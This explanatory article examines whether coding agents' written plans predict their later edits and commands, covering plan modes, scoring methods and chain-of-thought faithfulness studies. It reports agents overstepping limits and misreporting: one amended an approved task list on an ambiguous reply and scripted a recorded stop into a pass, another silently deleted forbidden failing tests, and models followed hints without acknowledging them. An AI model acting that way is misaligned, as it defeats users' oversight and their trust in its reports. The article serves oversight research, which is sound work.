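# Do coding agents' written plans predict what the agents then do?

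## What a coding agent's plan is, and what it would mean for it to predict

A coding agent is a program in which a language model works on software with little help, reading and editing files and running commands until it treats the task as finished. Many coding agents can first write a plan for the user to read and approve. The agent then does the work, often with nobody watching the individual steps. Approving the plan gives the user some control only if the plan predicts reasonably well what the agent will do to the code.

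Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because its documentation is detailed. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* distinguishes the model, which reasons about the task, from the tools, which let it search and edit files and run commands. The software around the model, called the harness, supplies the tools and manages the context, which is all the text available to the model at a given moment. Anthropic describes every session as the same loop, in which the model evaluates the prompt, calls a tool, receives the result and repeats. When a user asks for a fix to some failing tests, for example, the agent might run the tests, read the errors, find and read the relevant source files, edit them and run the tests again.

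The loop limits what any plan can contain, because the agent picks each step after seeing the result of the one before. A list of those six steps, written in advance, would leave out which files need editing and how. An agent that has already read some of the code can fill in more, but the rest depends on the results of tests it has not yet run.

A plan is text in which an agent says, before execution, what it will change, run and check. Execution is the file edits and commands that follow, and the trajectory is the full record of the agent's thoughts, actions and results on one task. What counts as a plan is a little unclear, because agents announce intentions all the time. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, count both formal task lists and passing remarks about the next few steps. They observe that an agent typically writes a task list early,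 in the terms of the user's request, and that the remarks come later, after the agent has read code, and follow the way the code is divided. The document a user approves is usually closer to a task list.

### One session in plan mode

Plan mode is a setting in which the agent explores and proposes a plan before it edits source files. Claude Code has one, and so does xAI's coding agent, which drafts a plan for approval before it edits anything, according to xAI's *Plan Mode*. The details below describe Claude Code's version as Anthropic documented it in November 2026.

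To request a plan from Claude Code, the user presses Shift+Tab or begins a request with "/plan". The agent then reads files and runs shell commands to explore the project. Claude Code blocks edits to the source until the user approves a plan, except in interactive terminal sessions where the user has made a "bypass permissions" mode available. Where auto mode is available, a second model, the classifier, reviews most exploratory commands by default. Otherwise, Claude Code asks the user about any command outside a built-in read-only set.

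Next the agent writes the plan. In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) examined the implementation and found that the plan is a markdown file (plain text with light formatting) with no other required structure. The harness instructs the agent to include only the recommended approach, not the alternatives, and to list the paths of the critical files to be modified. The plan should be short enough to scan but detailed enough to work from. A reader can use such a plan to predict which files the agent will change and what methods it will use, but rarely the individual lines of code. Ronacher also found that in the December 2025 version, the editing tools remained available during planning, and only repeated prompting kept the agent from using them. Anthropic's later documentation describes a block on edits during planning.

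When the plan is ready, the user gets a menu. One option approves the plan and continues in auto mode, where the classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Another approves the plan but has the user review each edit. A third sends the agent back to planning with comments. The user can also edit the plan in a text editor before the agent proceeds. Approval ends plan mode and switches the session to the permission mode the user picked. The agent then starts editing.

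The permission mode the user has granted at this point determines which kinds of action the agent may take without asking. Auto mode, for example, blocks actions that go beyond the user's request, target unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to stem from hostile text the agent has read. None of these criteria involves the plan, so the classifier can allow an edit to a file the plan didn't list if the edit seems to serve the request.

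Anthropic also documents a setting, off by default, that adds another option to the menu. This option approves the plan, clears the conversation and "starts implementing from the plan alone", which frees the space that planning took up. Normally, the files the agent read and the command output it saw stay in context. After the conversation is cleared, the plan's text is the main link to that earlier work, and the agent has to search the repository again for anything it learned but did not write down.

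Claude Code's documentation leaves it to the user to compare the edits with the approved plan. Anthropic's best-practices guide recommends letting the agent write code while "verifying against its plan", which means the agent checks its own work. The built-in review command looks for bugs, so users who want to check the changes against the plan must write their own review prompt, naming the work, the plan and what counts as a finding, and give it to a copy of the model with a fresh context. Anthropic warns that a reviewer told to look for gaps will usually report some even when the work is sound, so the number of mismatches from such a review is a poor measure of how far the agent departed from the plan.

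### What ties the execution to the plan

In an older style of automation, one program produces a plan and another carries it out step by step. *Harness Handbook* (2026), a work on making agent harnesses easier to edit, describes a similar modern design. Its planner writes each change as a pair of exact passages, the old text and the new, and a separate agent makes the replacements. That agent can search within a file but cannot list directories or open a shell, and it reads the target source only if a replacement fails. The planner also declares what it intends to modify, add and remove, and the system checks the execution against these declarations. Predicting the edits from such a plan is nearly trivial because the plan already contains them.

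In Claude Code and similar products, a single model usually writes the plan and then executes it, and no separate program reads the plan and holds the model to its steps. Anthropic's *Model configuration* describes an "opusplan" setting in which the larger Opus model plans and the smaller Sonnet model executes, but Sonnet receives the plan as text and can still depart from it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) describe the plans that harness developers write into agents' standing instructions as "*advisory* and without enforcement", which is equally true of an agent's own plan. As Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recall, Lucy Suchman made a similar argument about people four decades ago. She argued that plans are resources people draw on while acting, and that much of the appearance of having followed a plan comes from reconstruction afterwards.

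A coding agent's model is now usually reasoning-trained, meaning that its developer has used reinforcement learning (training by reward) to make it reason at length before it answers or acts. The reasoning it writes is called its chain of thought. Users often see little of it. Only 11.5% of the 5,851 recorded coding sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied contained any reasoning text, and the median length was 40 characters, which suggests summaries rather than the original. Users also can't always switch the reasoning off. Anthropic lists several current models that always think, including Opus 5.5 and the Fable models.

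A plan is therefore a different text from the chain of thought. The model writes the plan for a reader, after reasoning that the reader may never see. It can reason again before any later edit and reconsider the plan.

Spec-driven development puts more documents between the request and the code, using written specifications, plans and task lists to guide a coding agent. *Spec-Driven Development* (Piskala, 2026) describes a common workflow of specifying what the software should do, planning how to build it, implementing it in small tasks and validating the result against the specification. GitHub's Spec Kit has commands for the successive stages, with human review between them, and Amazon's Kiro takes the user through requirements, design and tasks before it generates any code. Teams differ in how much authority they give the specification. Some write it to guide the first version and then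 stop maintaining it, others use tests to keep it consistent with the code, and others use a tool such as Tessl to regenerate the code from the specification, which is all they edit.

Readers can predict different things from each of these documents. A specification might require that only the person who uploaded a photo can delete it. Many sequences of edits would satisfy that requirement, so a reader learns a good deal from it about how the finished program should behave but little about the steps the agent will take. The task list is much closer to a plan in the sense used above. Piskala also concedes that a model can produce different outputs on different runs from the same structured specification.

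### Four properties that come apart

Suppose a website logs its users out after five minutes. The owner asks an agent to fix this without installing any new libraries. The agent's plan is to change the expiry time in session.py, add a test for it and run the test suite. People who call this a good plan, or say the agent stuck to it, may mean any of several things.

*Predictive faithfulness* is how accurately the plan lets a reader forecast the execution. If the agent edits session.py, adds the test, runs the suite and stops, the forecast was accurate. If it also rewrites the login page, that is a departure from the plan, in this case an addition. An agent can also omit a step, substitute another or change the order. Part of any accurate forecast could be made without the plan. Someone who had seen only the request and the repository could have guessed that the agent would run the tests. That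 guess is a baseline forecast, and the plan is informative to the extent that it improves on the baseline.

*Causal influence* is how much the execution would change if the plan's text were different. Suppose the owner, before approving the plan, replaces "session.py" with the name of the file that holds the cookie settings. The text has influenced the agent if it now edits that file, but not, at least on this point, if it edits session.py anyway. In the second case, the original plan would still have been a correct forecast.

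*Obedience to the user* is whether the agent follows the user's instructions, which may differ from its own plan. Suppose the owner's instructions forbid installing a date library. If the agent plans to install one and does, the plan predicted the action accurately, but the agent disobeyed. An agent may also plan to install the library, notice the ban halfway through and do without. It then obeys the owner, but its plan is a less accurate forecast. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) studies this kind of obedience by examining whether agents follow explicit instructions in context files, the standing files of project rules that an agent loads. Such results are only indirect evidence about plans, since the agent did not write the rules. However, once the owner approves a plan, it works partly as an instruction, so a silent departure from it is both a failed forecast and, arguably, disobedience.

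*Plan quality* is whether carrying out the plan would solve the problem. If the real fault is a wrong clock on the server, the agent can change session.py exactly as planned and people will still be logged out after five minutes. A better agent would learn from its own test that the change hadn't worked, drop the plan and look elsewhere. So a departure from the plan need not be a fault, but it matters a good deal whether the agent announces it, meaning that it tells the user before or when it departs. An owner who is told about the clock can replace the old forecast with a better one.

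### Prediction without causation

A close match between plan and execution is only weak evidence that the agent was following the plan, because the two have common causes. The same model produces both, from the same request and the same repository, and often with the same files still in context. If training has given the model a strong habit of writing a test after every fix, both its plans and its edits will tend to include a test, and it might still write the test if that step were deleted from the plan.

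Liu and colleagues' results show that a model can follow a plan out of habit, without being given it. They examined 21,120 trajectories of SWE-agent, a research harness that gives the model a standard plan for fixing a reported bug: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code, and validate the patch. In one condition, they removed the plan and told the agent only to resolve the issue. With the model Devstral-small, most trajectories still went through the four phases in the standard order. GPT-5 mini followed part of the sequence, often without reproducing the bug, while two DeepSeek models mostly just found the code and patched it. Someone who had the standard plan could therefore have predicted the broad course of most Devstral-small runs in this condition, even though the model never saw the plan.

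The evidence is indirect, because people wrote the standard plan and its four phases are much less detailed than a list of files and edits. The plan also had an effect, since all four models resolved fewer issues without it. But an agent's own plan and its actions are, if anything, more likely to have common causes, because the same model chooses the steps and carries them out.

The reason a plan matches the agent's actions may not matter to a user who only wants to know what the agent will do, but it matters to one who wants to change what the agent does. A user who deletes a risky step before approving the plan is relying on the plan to influence the agent, and a long record of accurate plans does not establish that the agent will leave the step out. A plan can also influence an agent's actions without predicting them in much detail. For example, "Run the tests and fix whatever fails" may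 guide everything an agent does for an hour while giving the reader almost no information about which files it will change.

Clearing the context changes this balance by removing one common cause of the plan and the work, the material the agent gathered while exploring. The model's habits, the repository and the plan remain, so the plan probably has more influence on the work. It may not predict the work any better, though, because an agent that has to read the code again may come to a different view of it.

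## How to score a plan against the edits and commands that follow

An evaluator scores a plan by turning it into a list of predictions and checking each one against a record of what the agent did. Mistakes are most likely when the evaluator decides which version of the plan to score, what it predicts, and which changes the agent made.

### Preparing the plan and the record

The evaluator should first save the plan as it stood when execution began. Agents revise their plans as they work, and a step added after an edit may only describe that edit. In the planning setup of *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), the agent maintains a stored plan, and the harness shows the model the current version before each call but doesn't keep earlier versions in the trajectory. Someone who reads only the last version would probably overestimate how much the agent foresaw. *FlowPlan*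 (2026), a system in which agents plan changes to individual functions, does keep a history, but the agent may already have edited a file by the time it plans the change, so the evaluator also needs to know when the agent made each prediction.

Approved task lists can change too. In *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, Abdo and Brom (2026) studied nine pieces of their own work, from a Fortran solver to book revisions. Claude Code carried out each one under a strict sequence of specification, plan and task list. The workflow had no rule for amending the task list during execution, but the main agent amended it anyway. In one case it took an ambiguous reply as consent and added four tasks to a list the users had already approved. Scoring against the amended list would count those tasks as correct predictions.

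Next, the evaluator extracts the predictions that are specific enough to be wrong. These may concern which files the agent will change, which commands it will run, which tests it will add, the order of the work, or what it will leave alone. The evaluator should do this before seeing the execution, because in hindsight "tidy up related code" can seem to predict almost any edit.

Plans vary in how much an evaluator can check. Abubakar, Mohsenimofidi and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study of Agent Plans for Agentic AI Coding Tools*, screened 36,710 GitHub repositories and found 85 plan files. Of these, 54 had sections on implementation steps, 46 on files and locations, and 40 on testing and validation. However, 66 of the plans came from a single repository, and the records do not show whether an agent drafted a given plan or ever carried it out. One of the more checkable plans is for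 moving a project's automated tests from one service to another. It names files such as composer.json and phpunit.xml, includes a run of the PHPUnit tests, and calls for confirming that the new setup works before retiring the old one. An evaluator can look for those files, the test command and that order in the agent's edits and commands.

An evaluator should use the files and the command log to establish what the agent did, since the agent's own summary may be wrong. *Harness Handbook* takes its record from the diff, which lists the changes to the repository between the start and end of the work. Its planner declares a renamed file as one removal and one addition, and an evaluator needs a convention like this to count renames the same way in the plan and the diff.

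A final diff misses whatever the agent did and then undid. For example, one of Abdo and Brom's agents ran an extra inspection that created a folder and then deleted it. *Before the First Edit?* (2026) shows that searching the command log for words that suggest editing also misses some shell commands that change files. In a separate set of runs, the researchers computed a hash (a short fingerprint of a file's contents) for every Python file before and after each action. These hashes, together with the full command log, would catch most of what a final diff misses.

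Some of the recorded changes may not be the agent's. After each block of tasks, Abdo and Brom's main agent compared an inventory of the project folder with one from the start of the round to find changes that no task had declared. It flagged such changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six of these came from a cloud-sync program that wrote temporary files or altered existing ones. In three more, the main agent had made changes outside any task, apparently at the users' request or with their permission. Another came from a verification command that rebuilt some files. Only one came from an agent that went beyond its task on its own initiative, by running a syntax check that left cache files behind. A script that counted every unexpected change as a departure would have misclassified most of them.

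The inventory also missed files outside the project folder and a user's edit to a chapter that a running task had already declared. The main agent judged its own checks, and it once ran a script to change a recorded stop to a pass, though the script altered the wrong row. An evaluator can avoid most of these problems by running the agent on an isolated copy of the repository and having a separate program keep the record.

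### Precision, recall and the baseline

Let P be the set of files that the plan says the agent will change, and A the set of files that the agent does change. P ∩ A is the set of files in both, and vertical bars mean the number of files in a set. Then:

precision = |P ∩ A| / |P|

recall = |P ∩ A| / |A|

Precision is the share of planned files that the agent changed, so it falls when the agent skips planned work. Recall is the share of changed files that the plan named, so it falls when the agent does unplanned work.

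Suppose a user asks an agent to add password resets to a website. The plan lists six files: routes.py, users.py, mailer.py, tokens.py, config.py and a new test file, test_reset.py. The agent changes all of them except config.py. It also changes models.py, a database migration and an older test, so five of the eight files it changes were in the plan. The plan's precision is 5/6, or 0.83, and its recall is 5/8, or 0.63.

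Now suppose a developer reads the request and looks through the repository but does not see the plan. The developer guesses five files and gets four right, but leaves out tokens.py and wrongly includes login.html. This baseline forecast has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.50. The table also includes a padded plan, discussed below. Its F1 scores combine precision and recall in a common measure equal to 2|P ∩ A| / (|P| + |A|).

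| Forecast | Files named | Files correct | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Baseline | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Padded plan | 40 | 8 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

The plan adds 0.03 to precision and 0.13 to recall, and the only correct file it adds is tokens.py. Anyone who understood the request could have predicted most of what the plan got right. The extra file might still matter a great deal to the reader, for instance if it controls who can reset a password, but neither score reflects that.

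The size of the gain depends on how much effort the baseline forecaster makes. A developer who only glances at the folder names will forecast badly and make the plan look informative, while one who explores the code for as long as the agent did will nearly be writing a second plan. Evaluators should therefore say who made the baseline forecast and what they had access to. *A Time-Consistent Benchmark for Repository-Level Software Engineering Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure that evaluators could adapt. An agent lists the files it considers relevant to a requested change, and the benchmark compares the list with the files in the historical pull request, the set of changes the project received at the time. To score a plan, evaluators would replace the historical files with the ones the agent itself changed, because a plan can differ completely from the historical solution and still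 predict very well what the agent does.

A plan can easily score high on either precision or recall alone. A plan that names 40 files, including all eight that the agent changes, has perfect recall but a precision of only 8/40, or 0.20. A plan that names only routes.py, which almost any solution would touch, has a precision of 1.0 but a recall of 0.13. Plain accuracy, the share of all files that the plan classifies correctly, would be a worse measure than either. If the website's repository has 1,000 files, the original plan classifies 99.6% of them correctly and a blank plan 99.2%, since the agent leaves nearly all of them alone. For the same reason, a plan deserves little credit for files it merely doesn't mention, but an explicit promise, such as leaving the login page untouched, is worth checking separately.

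Vague plans are harder to score. "Update the login code and anything else that needs it" names no files, so its recall is zero and its precision is undefined. If a generous evaluator instead counts "anything else" as covering every edit, nothing the agent does can prove the plan wrong. Leaving such plans out of the average also rewards vagueness, because the remaining plans may be the better ones. The evaluator should at least report how many plans contained nothing checkable.

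A more direct approach is to have people predict the agent's edits. One group sees the request and the repository, a comparable group also sees the plan, and both list the files they expect the agent to change. The difference between the groups' scores measures how much the plan helps people predict those files, which is what predictive faithfulness is about. A vague plan then gets credit for whatever information it conveys, and readers of the 40-file plan can judge which files are padding.

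Scoring by file is coarse, because an agent that edits users.py for an unrelated reason gets the same score as one that edits it as planned. *MemDev-Bench* (2026), which compares agents' patches with reference solutions, also defines recall for lines and for edits. Line recall requires a match in the location and in whether the agent added or deleted something, and edit recall requires the text to match as well. Few plans are detailed enough for either measure. *FlowPlan* works at the level of functions, which seems more practical. It converts the planned and actual changes into changes to a graph of the function, then grades how well they match, allowing for different graph changes that have the planned effect. It also checks for modified functions that the plan didn't mention.

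### Scoring the order of the work

Precision and recall ignore the order of steps, which can matter a lot. For example, backing up a database before altering it is much safer than backing it up afterward. Some benchmarks of explicit instructions, such as ANCHOR, therefore include constraints on the order of work.

To score an agent's actions against its plan, Liu and colleagues note when each planned phase first occurs, find the largest group of phases that started in the planned order, and divide its size by the number of phases in the plan. In one of their examples, an agent given the standard four-phase plan began reproducing the bug at its first action and looked for the relevant code, which the plan put first, only at its fifth. It patched at its eighth action and validated at its tenth. Three of the four phases started in the planned order, so the score was 0.75.

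They combine this score with two others, one for how many of the planned phases occurred and one that falls when the agent adds phases of its own. The combined score can be high even when one of the three is low. When they removed bug reproduction from the plan, Devstral-small's successful runs had perfect average scores for including the remaining phases and for their order, but scored only 0.53 for not adding phases. Their combined score was still 0.80.

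Scoring a plan against an agent's actions resembles conformance checking, which business analysts have long used to check whether a company handles its orders or invoices as its procedures require. The method compares a log of events with a model of the intended process, finds the violations and computes a fitness score (*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, 2025). *AgentLTL* (2026) adapts the idea to language-model agents by treating their tool calls as the events.

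Token replay is one way to compute fitness. The evaluator draws the plan as a network in which each step consumes a token left by the step before it and produces one for the step after. (These tokens are just counters and have nothing to do with the units of text that language models process.) The evaluator then goes through the agent's actions in order and keeps four counts. The number of tokens produced is p, including one that starts the process, and the number consumed is c, including one removed at the end. Whenever the agent takes a step before its token is available, the evaluator supplies the token and adds one to m, the number missing. Tokens that nothing has consumed by the end are the remaining tokens, r. Then:

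fitness = ½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p)

In the earlier example of the website that logs its users out too early, the agent plans to edit session.py, add a test and run the test suite. Suppose it makes the edit, runs the suite and only then adds the test.

| Event | p | c | m | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | The edit has its token |
| Edit session.py | 2 | 1 | 0 | The edit leaves a token for adding the test |
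| Run the suite | 3 | 2 | 1 | The token for this step is missing, so the evaluator supplies it |
| Add the test | 4 | 3 | 1 | This step leaves a token for running the suite |
| End | 4 | 4 | 1 | The evaluator removes the final token, and one other remains |

With m = 1, r = 1 and both p and c equal to 4, fitness is ½(1 − ¼) + ½(1 − ¼), or 0.75. The leftover token indicates that the agent never ran its new test, which is a practical problem. If it had skipped the test altogether, p and c would both be 3 and fitness would be 0.67.

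Fitness depends heavily on how the evaluator draws the network. An agent that follows all three steps and then sensibly runs the suite a second time scores only 0.80 unless the network allows repeats. The network also has no place for actions the plan never mentioned. If the evaluator skips those actions, an agent could rewrite half the website between two planned steps and still have perfect fitness, so fitness cannot replace the file scores. Replay also repairs each error where it finds it, so it may overstate the number of departures. Another method, alignment, avoids this by searching for the permitted sequence closest to what the agent did.

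A stricter rule passes a run only if the agent completed every step of its plan in order. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to plans that the agents wrote themselves. The scoring program matches steps to actions in sequence, allows extra actions in between and ignores steps that cannot be matched to any action. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, only 12% to 25% of runs passed, depending on the model, when the agent had its plan in context but nothing enforced it.

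Those figures are low partly because a single missed step fails the whole run. If an agent had an independent 80% chance of completing each step in order, it would complete all of a five-step plan only about 33% of the time. At the same rate per step, it would complete longer plans even less often. With Qwen3.6-35B, the pass rate fell from 48% for the shortest plans to 6% for plans of eight to ten steps. This compounding explains some of that decline, so it would be useful to score each step as well.

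### Classifying the departures

After the evaluator matches the plan to the execution, the remaining differences are additions, omissions, substitutions and changes of order. In the password example, the three unplanned files are additions and config.py is an omission. But if the agent put the setting meant for config.py in models.py instead, one substitution describes the change better than an omission and an addition.

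The type of departure says little about how serious it is. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) includes a sample audit of an agent whose task was to fix a date-parsing bug without touching anything outside the parser. Had its plan said only that it would fix the bug, every other change would have been an addition:

| Addition | Did the user's request cover it? | Did the agent disclose it? | Consequences |
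|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatted the parser file and renamed three helper functions | The fix did not need it | Yes, in the final summary | Easy to reverse |
| Deleted two failing tests | No, the user had forbidden it | No | Recoverable from version control |
| Changed the settings for the team's automated tests | No, the user had forbidden it | Yes, in the final summary | Affects the whole team |

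The agent disclosed two of these additions, but only in its summary at the end. Neither counts as an announced departure, because the user had no chance to object before or during the change. An evaluator should record whether and when the agent disclosed each departure.

Edits that the plan didn't mention may also be necessary. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) finds that on average only 11% of the code units in an agent's patch are unneeded. Agents' patches had 2.33 times as many lines as developers' patches, but most of the extra editing was in tests, and the ratio was 1.09 outside the test files. These findings are evidence about what the task required, not what any plan had foreseen, but they suggest scoring test files separately so that a few unannounced tests don't hide how well the plan predicted changes to the program itself.

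Some evaluators don't penalize helpful additions. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes a system in which one model turns a diff into a plain list of changes, without seeing the agent's own summary, and another compares the list with the developer's inferred intent. The second model penalizes unrequested changes only if they are risky or clearly out of scope. That is reasonable for deciding what a reviewer should worry about. But an evaluator measuring prediction should count a helpful change against the plan if the plan didn't predict it, and note separately that the change was helpful.

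Departures justified by new facts, such as finding that the server's clock is wrong, need similar treatment, because the original forecast was still mistaken. The evaluator should call a departure justified only if the trajectory shows that the agent learned something after writing the plan that made the planned step a poor choice. The agent's own explanation is weaker evidence, because the agent may have come up with it after departing from the plan. If the relevant fact was in a file the agent read while planning, the plan was careless.

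When an agent announces a new plan, the evaluator can score it as a second forecast, covering only the remaining work. This gives the user one score for the plan they approved and another for how well the agent kept them informed. Liu and colleagues recommend treating compliance as a signal rather than a goal to maximize. In some runs, their agents followed the instruction to reproduce a bug, wrote an incorrect test and got stuck trying to satisfy it. Without a plan, the same model skipped that phase and fixed the bug.

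### Repeated runs and unreliable judges

An agent can do different things on different runs with the same plan, so a single run is weak evidence of how predictable the agent is. Liu and colleagues ran the standard-plan condition three times and found statistically significant differences between runs. All three runs had the same outcome (resolved or unresolved) for 401 of 497 issues with GPT-5 mini, but for only 287 with DeepSeek-R1.

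For a plan the agent wrote itself, the evaluator can keep the plan fixed and restart the execution several times from the same state. If the agent changes routes.py in all ten runs and models.py in five, no plan could reliably predict the change to models.py, and a wrong prediction about that file reflects the agent's variability as much as the plan's quality. Generating a new plan for each run instead measures how well the agent's plans forecast its work in general. Both designs are useful, but mixing their results would make it hard to tell a bad plan from an erratic execution.

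The comparison with the baseline should use the same tasks for both forecasts, because some tasks are much easier to predict than others. *Time-Consistent Evaluation of Hierarchical Code Graphs for SWE Agents* (2026) does this for predictions of which files a pull request will change. It takes the difference in F1 on each task and estimates the uncertainty by resampling the tasks 10,000 times. It also reports how often a system names exactly the right files and how often it finds none of them. An average alone might not distinguish an agent whose plans are always roughly right from one whose plans are usually perfect but occasionally useless, and the second agent would be much harder to rely on.

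Matching a plan's steps to an agent's actions can introduce errors. Fixed rules can compare file names and many commands, and *MANTRA* (2026), which builds tests of whether agents follow written procedures, favors such rules because language models' judgments vary. But a step like "simplify the login logic" needs interpretation. Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?*, tested a language model as a judge of whether agents had followed their plans. It caught 89% of the plan-following errors that human annotators had identified, but only 52% of its flags matched the annotators' list. The researchers note that the annotations were incomplete, so the judge was probably more precise than this suggests.

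The judge's scores matched human scores 86% of the time on a three-level scale and were similar across five repetitions, though repeating the scoring does not correct an error that the judge makes every time. The evidence about coding agents is also indirect, because the plans came from research agents that searched the web. The coding agent in the same study wrote no explicit plan for the judge to assess.

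Human judges also find it ambiguous whether an agent preserved its plan. Two annotators independently judged this for 100 of Oota and colleagues' agents and agreed on 71. Their kappa was 0.35, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The matching program agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other, but this doesn't show that the program was right. The tasks were simulated household chores, such as cleaning a mug, and plans for software could be easier or harder to judge.

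Agreement is much higher on narrower questions. When two members of Liu's team sorted 320 actions into the four standard phases, their labels and the program's had a kappa of 0.99. An evaluator will therefore get more reliable results by asking people whether a particular command ran a new test than by asking whether the agent broadly followed its plan. Where interpretation is unavoidable, two people should label a sample so that readers can see how much of the measured mismatch might come from disagreement about what the plan means.

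### How well developers forecast their own changes

Software developers also make incomplete plans, and their record gives some idea of what to expect from an agent. Lindvall and Sandahl (1998), in *How Well Do Experienced Software Developers Predict Software Change*, followed an industrial project for four years. As a normal part of their work on two releases, the developers predicted which classes (units of object-oriented code) they would have to change for each new requirement. The predictions were largely correct, but many more classes changed than the developers had predicted, so precision was high and recall was much lower.

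The comparison with agents is loose, because a release takes far longer than a typical agent session and classes are not files. But the result suggests that low recall is a common problem in forecasting software changes, not necessarily a sign that an agent is disregarding its plan, and that users should treat a plan's list of files as a minimum. Lindvall and Sandahl also found that the developers didn't know how well they predicted change, which is a reason to measure an agent's forecasts instead of asking how confident it is.

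## What chain-of-thought research implies for written plans

Before coding agents had plan modes, researchers were already asking whether a model's chain of thought accounts for its answer. Most of their experiments use exam questions and involve no code, so they are indirect evidence about plans. They are still useful because a plan, like a chain of thought, is text that a model writes before it answers or acts, and users rely on both in much the same way.

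### The hint test

A researcher can't directly observe why a model gave an answer, but can give it a reason to choose a particular one. In a hint test, the researcher asks the model a question, then asks it again with a cue added, such as a note that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the cue probably caused the switch. The researcher then checks whether the chain of thought from the second run acknowledges the cue. The score is the share of switched answers whose chain of thought acknowledges it.

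Small design choices affect what a switch means. *CRoS* (2026), which proposes a way to train models toward more faithful reasoning, uses only cues that suggest wrong answers and only questions that the model got right without a cue. The model's own errors are then unlikely to explain a switch. It also uses open-ended questions, since a model choosing among four options will sometimes pick the suggested one by chance.

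*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) biased prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority, and found that models followed such cues without mentioning them. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the method to that paper. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) put six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions for two reasoning-trained models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had influenced it 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%.

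Young tried the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight reasoning-trained models, meaning models that anyone can download. The test used 498 multiple-choice questions and took 41,832 runs. Five of the hints added text to the prompt, and these switched 10,276 answers. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with little relation to the models' size. It also varied a lot by hint:

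| What the hint told the model | Switched answers | Reasoning acknowledged the hint |
|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A professor favors this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorized access to the key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

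The percentages depend heavily on the judge. When Young used keyword rules backed by a panel of three other models, the overall rate was 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint was 97.3% instead of 53.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% with the Sonnet judge, nearly twice what Chen and colleagues had reported. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, broader judging criteria and possible updates to the model. It seems safe to conclude that models' reasoning often omits a cue that changed the answer, but these studies don't establish a reliable rate.

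Newer commercial models are harder to test. The LessWrong post *hint based cot faithfulness evals still mostly work on* covers recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, which show only a summary of their reasoning, so a cue missing from the summary may have been in the full reasoning.

Some researchers also dispute what an omission means. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) that the absence of hint words does not by itself prove that the reasoning was unfaithful. METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, points out in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that the usual hints are so simple that a model can use them without writing anything down. It therefore gave models math problems too hard for them to solve without help, along with clues that often took some working out. One clue was a fake record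 of a code change that gave the answer as a sum to calculate.

When models could not use a clue without written reasoning, they almost always wrote out the steps. Among 21,272 such trajectories, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its reasoning about the clue nor mentioned using it. A second model that read the reasoning without seeing the clue detected 99.3% of the cases of clue use and correctly identified 96.2% of the genuine solutions. METR had to prompt the models to get them to use the clues reliably, and notes that this may have made them mention the clues more often.

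If the same is true of coding, a one-line comment in a source file could change an agent's approach without leaving any trace in its reasoning, while an elaborate scheme to get around a failing check would probably show up there. That is reassuring for someone who can read the chain of thought, but the user who approves a plan usually can't read it.

### What the visible text leaves out

A plan is visible text written after reasoning that is often hidden, so it matters how much of that reasoning appears in the plan. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young returned to the same 12 models and examined 10,506 cases in which a model had given the wrong answer that the hint suggested. For each case, Young searched the chain of thought and the visible answer separately for words related to the hint.

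| Chain of thought mentions the hint | Visible answer mentions the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Yes | No | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| No | Yes | 48 | 0.5% |
| No | No | 1,236 | 11.8% |

In more than half of the cases, then, someone who read only the answer would have missed an influence they could have noticed in the reasoning. The share of cases in which only the reasoning mentioned the hint differed greatly between models, at 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B and 93.0% for GPT-OSS-120B. None of GPT-OSS-120B's 819 visible answers mentioned a hint, even though its reasoning had the second-highest acknowledgment rate in *Lie to Me*. A model can therefore mention hints unusually often in its private reasoning and still leave them out of its visible text.

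However, the 55.4% figure probably overstates how much a plan would leave out. The search terms included ordinary words such as "source," "pattern" and "consistent," which are likely to appear by chance in reasoning that runs to thousands of words. More importantly, Young read more than 60 cases and found that the models with the largest gaps usually answered with a bare letter. A single letter has no room to acknowledge anything, whereas a plan runs to several paragraphs and the user expects it to give at least some reasons.

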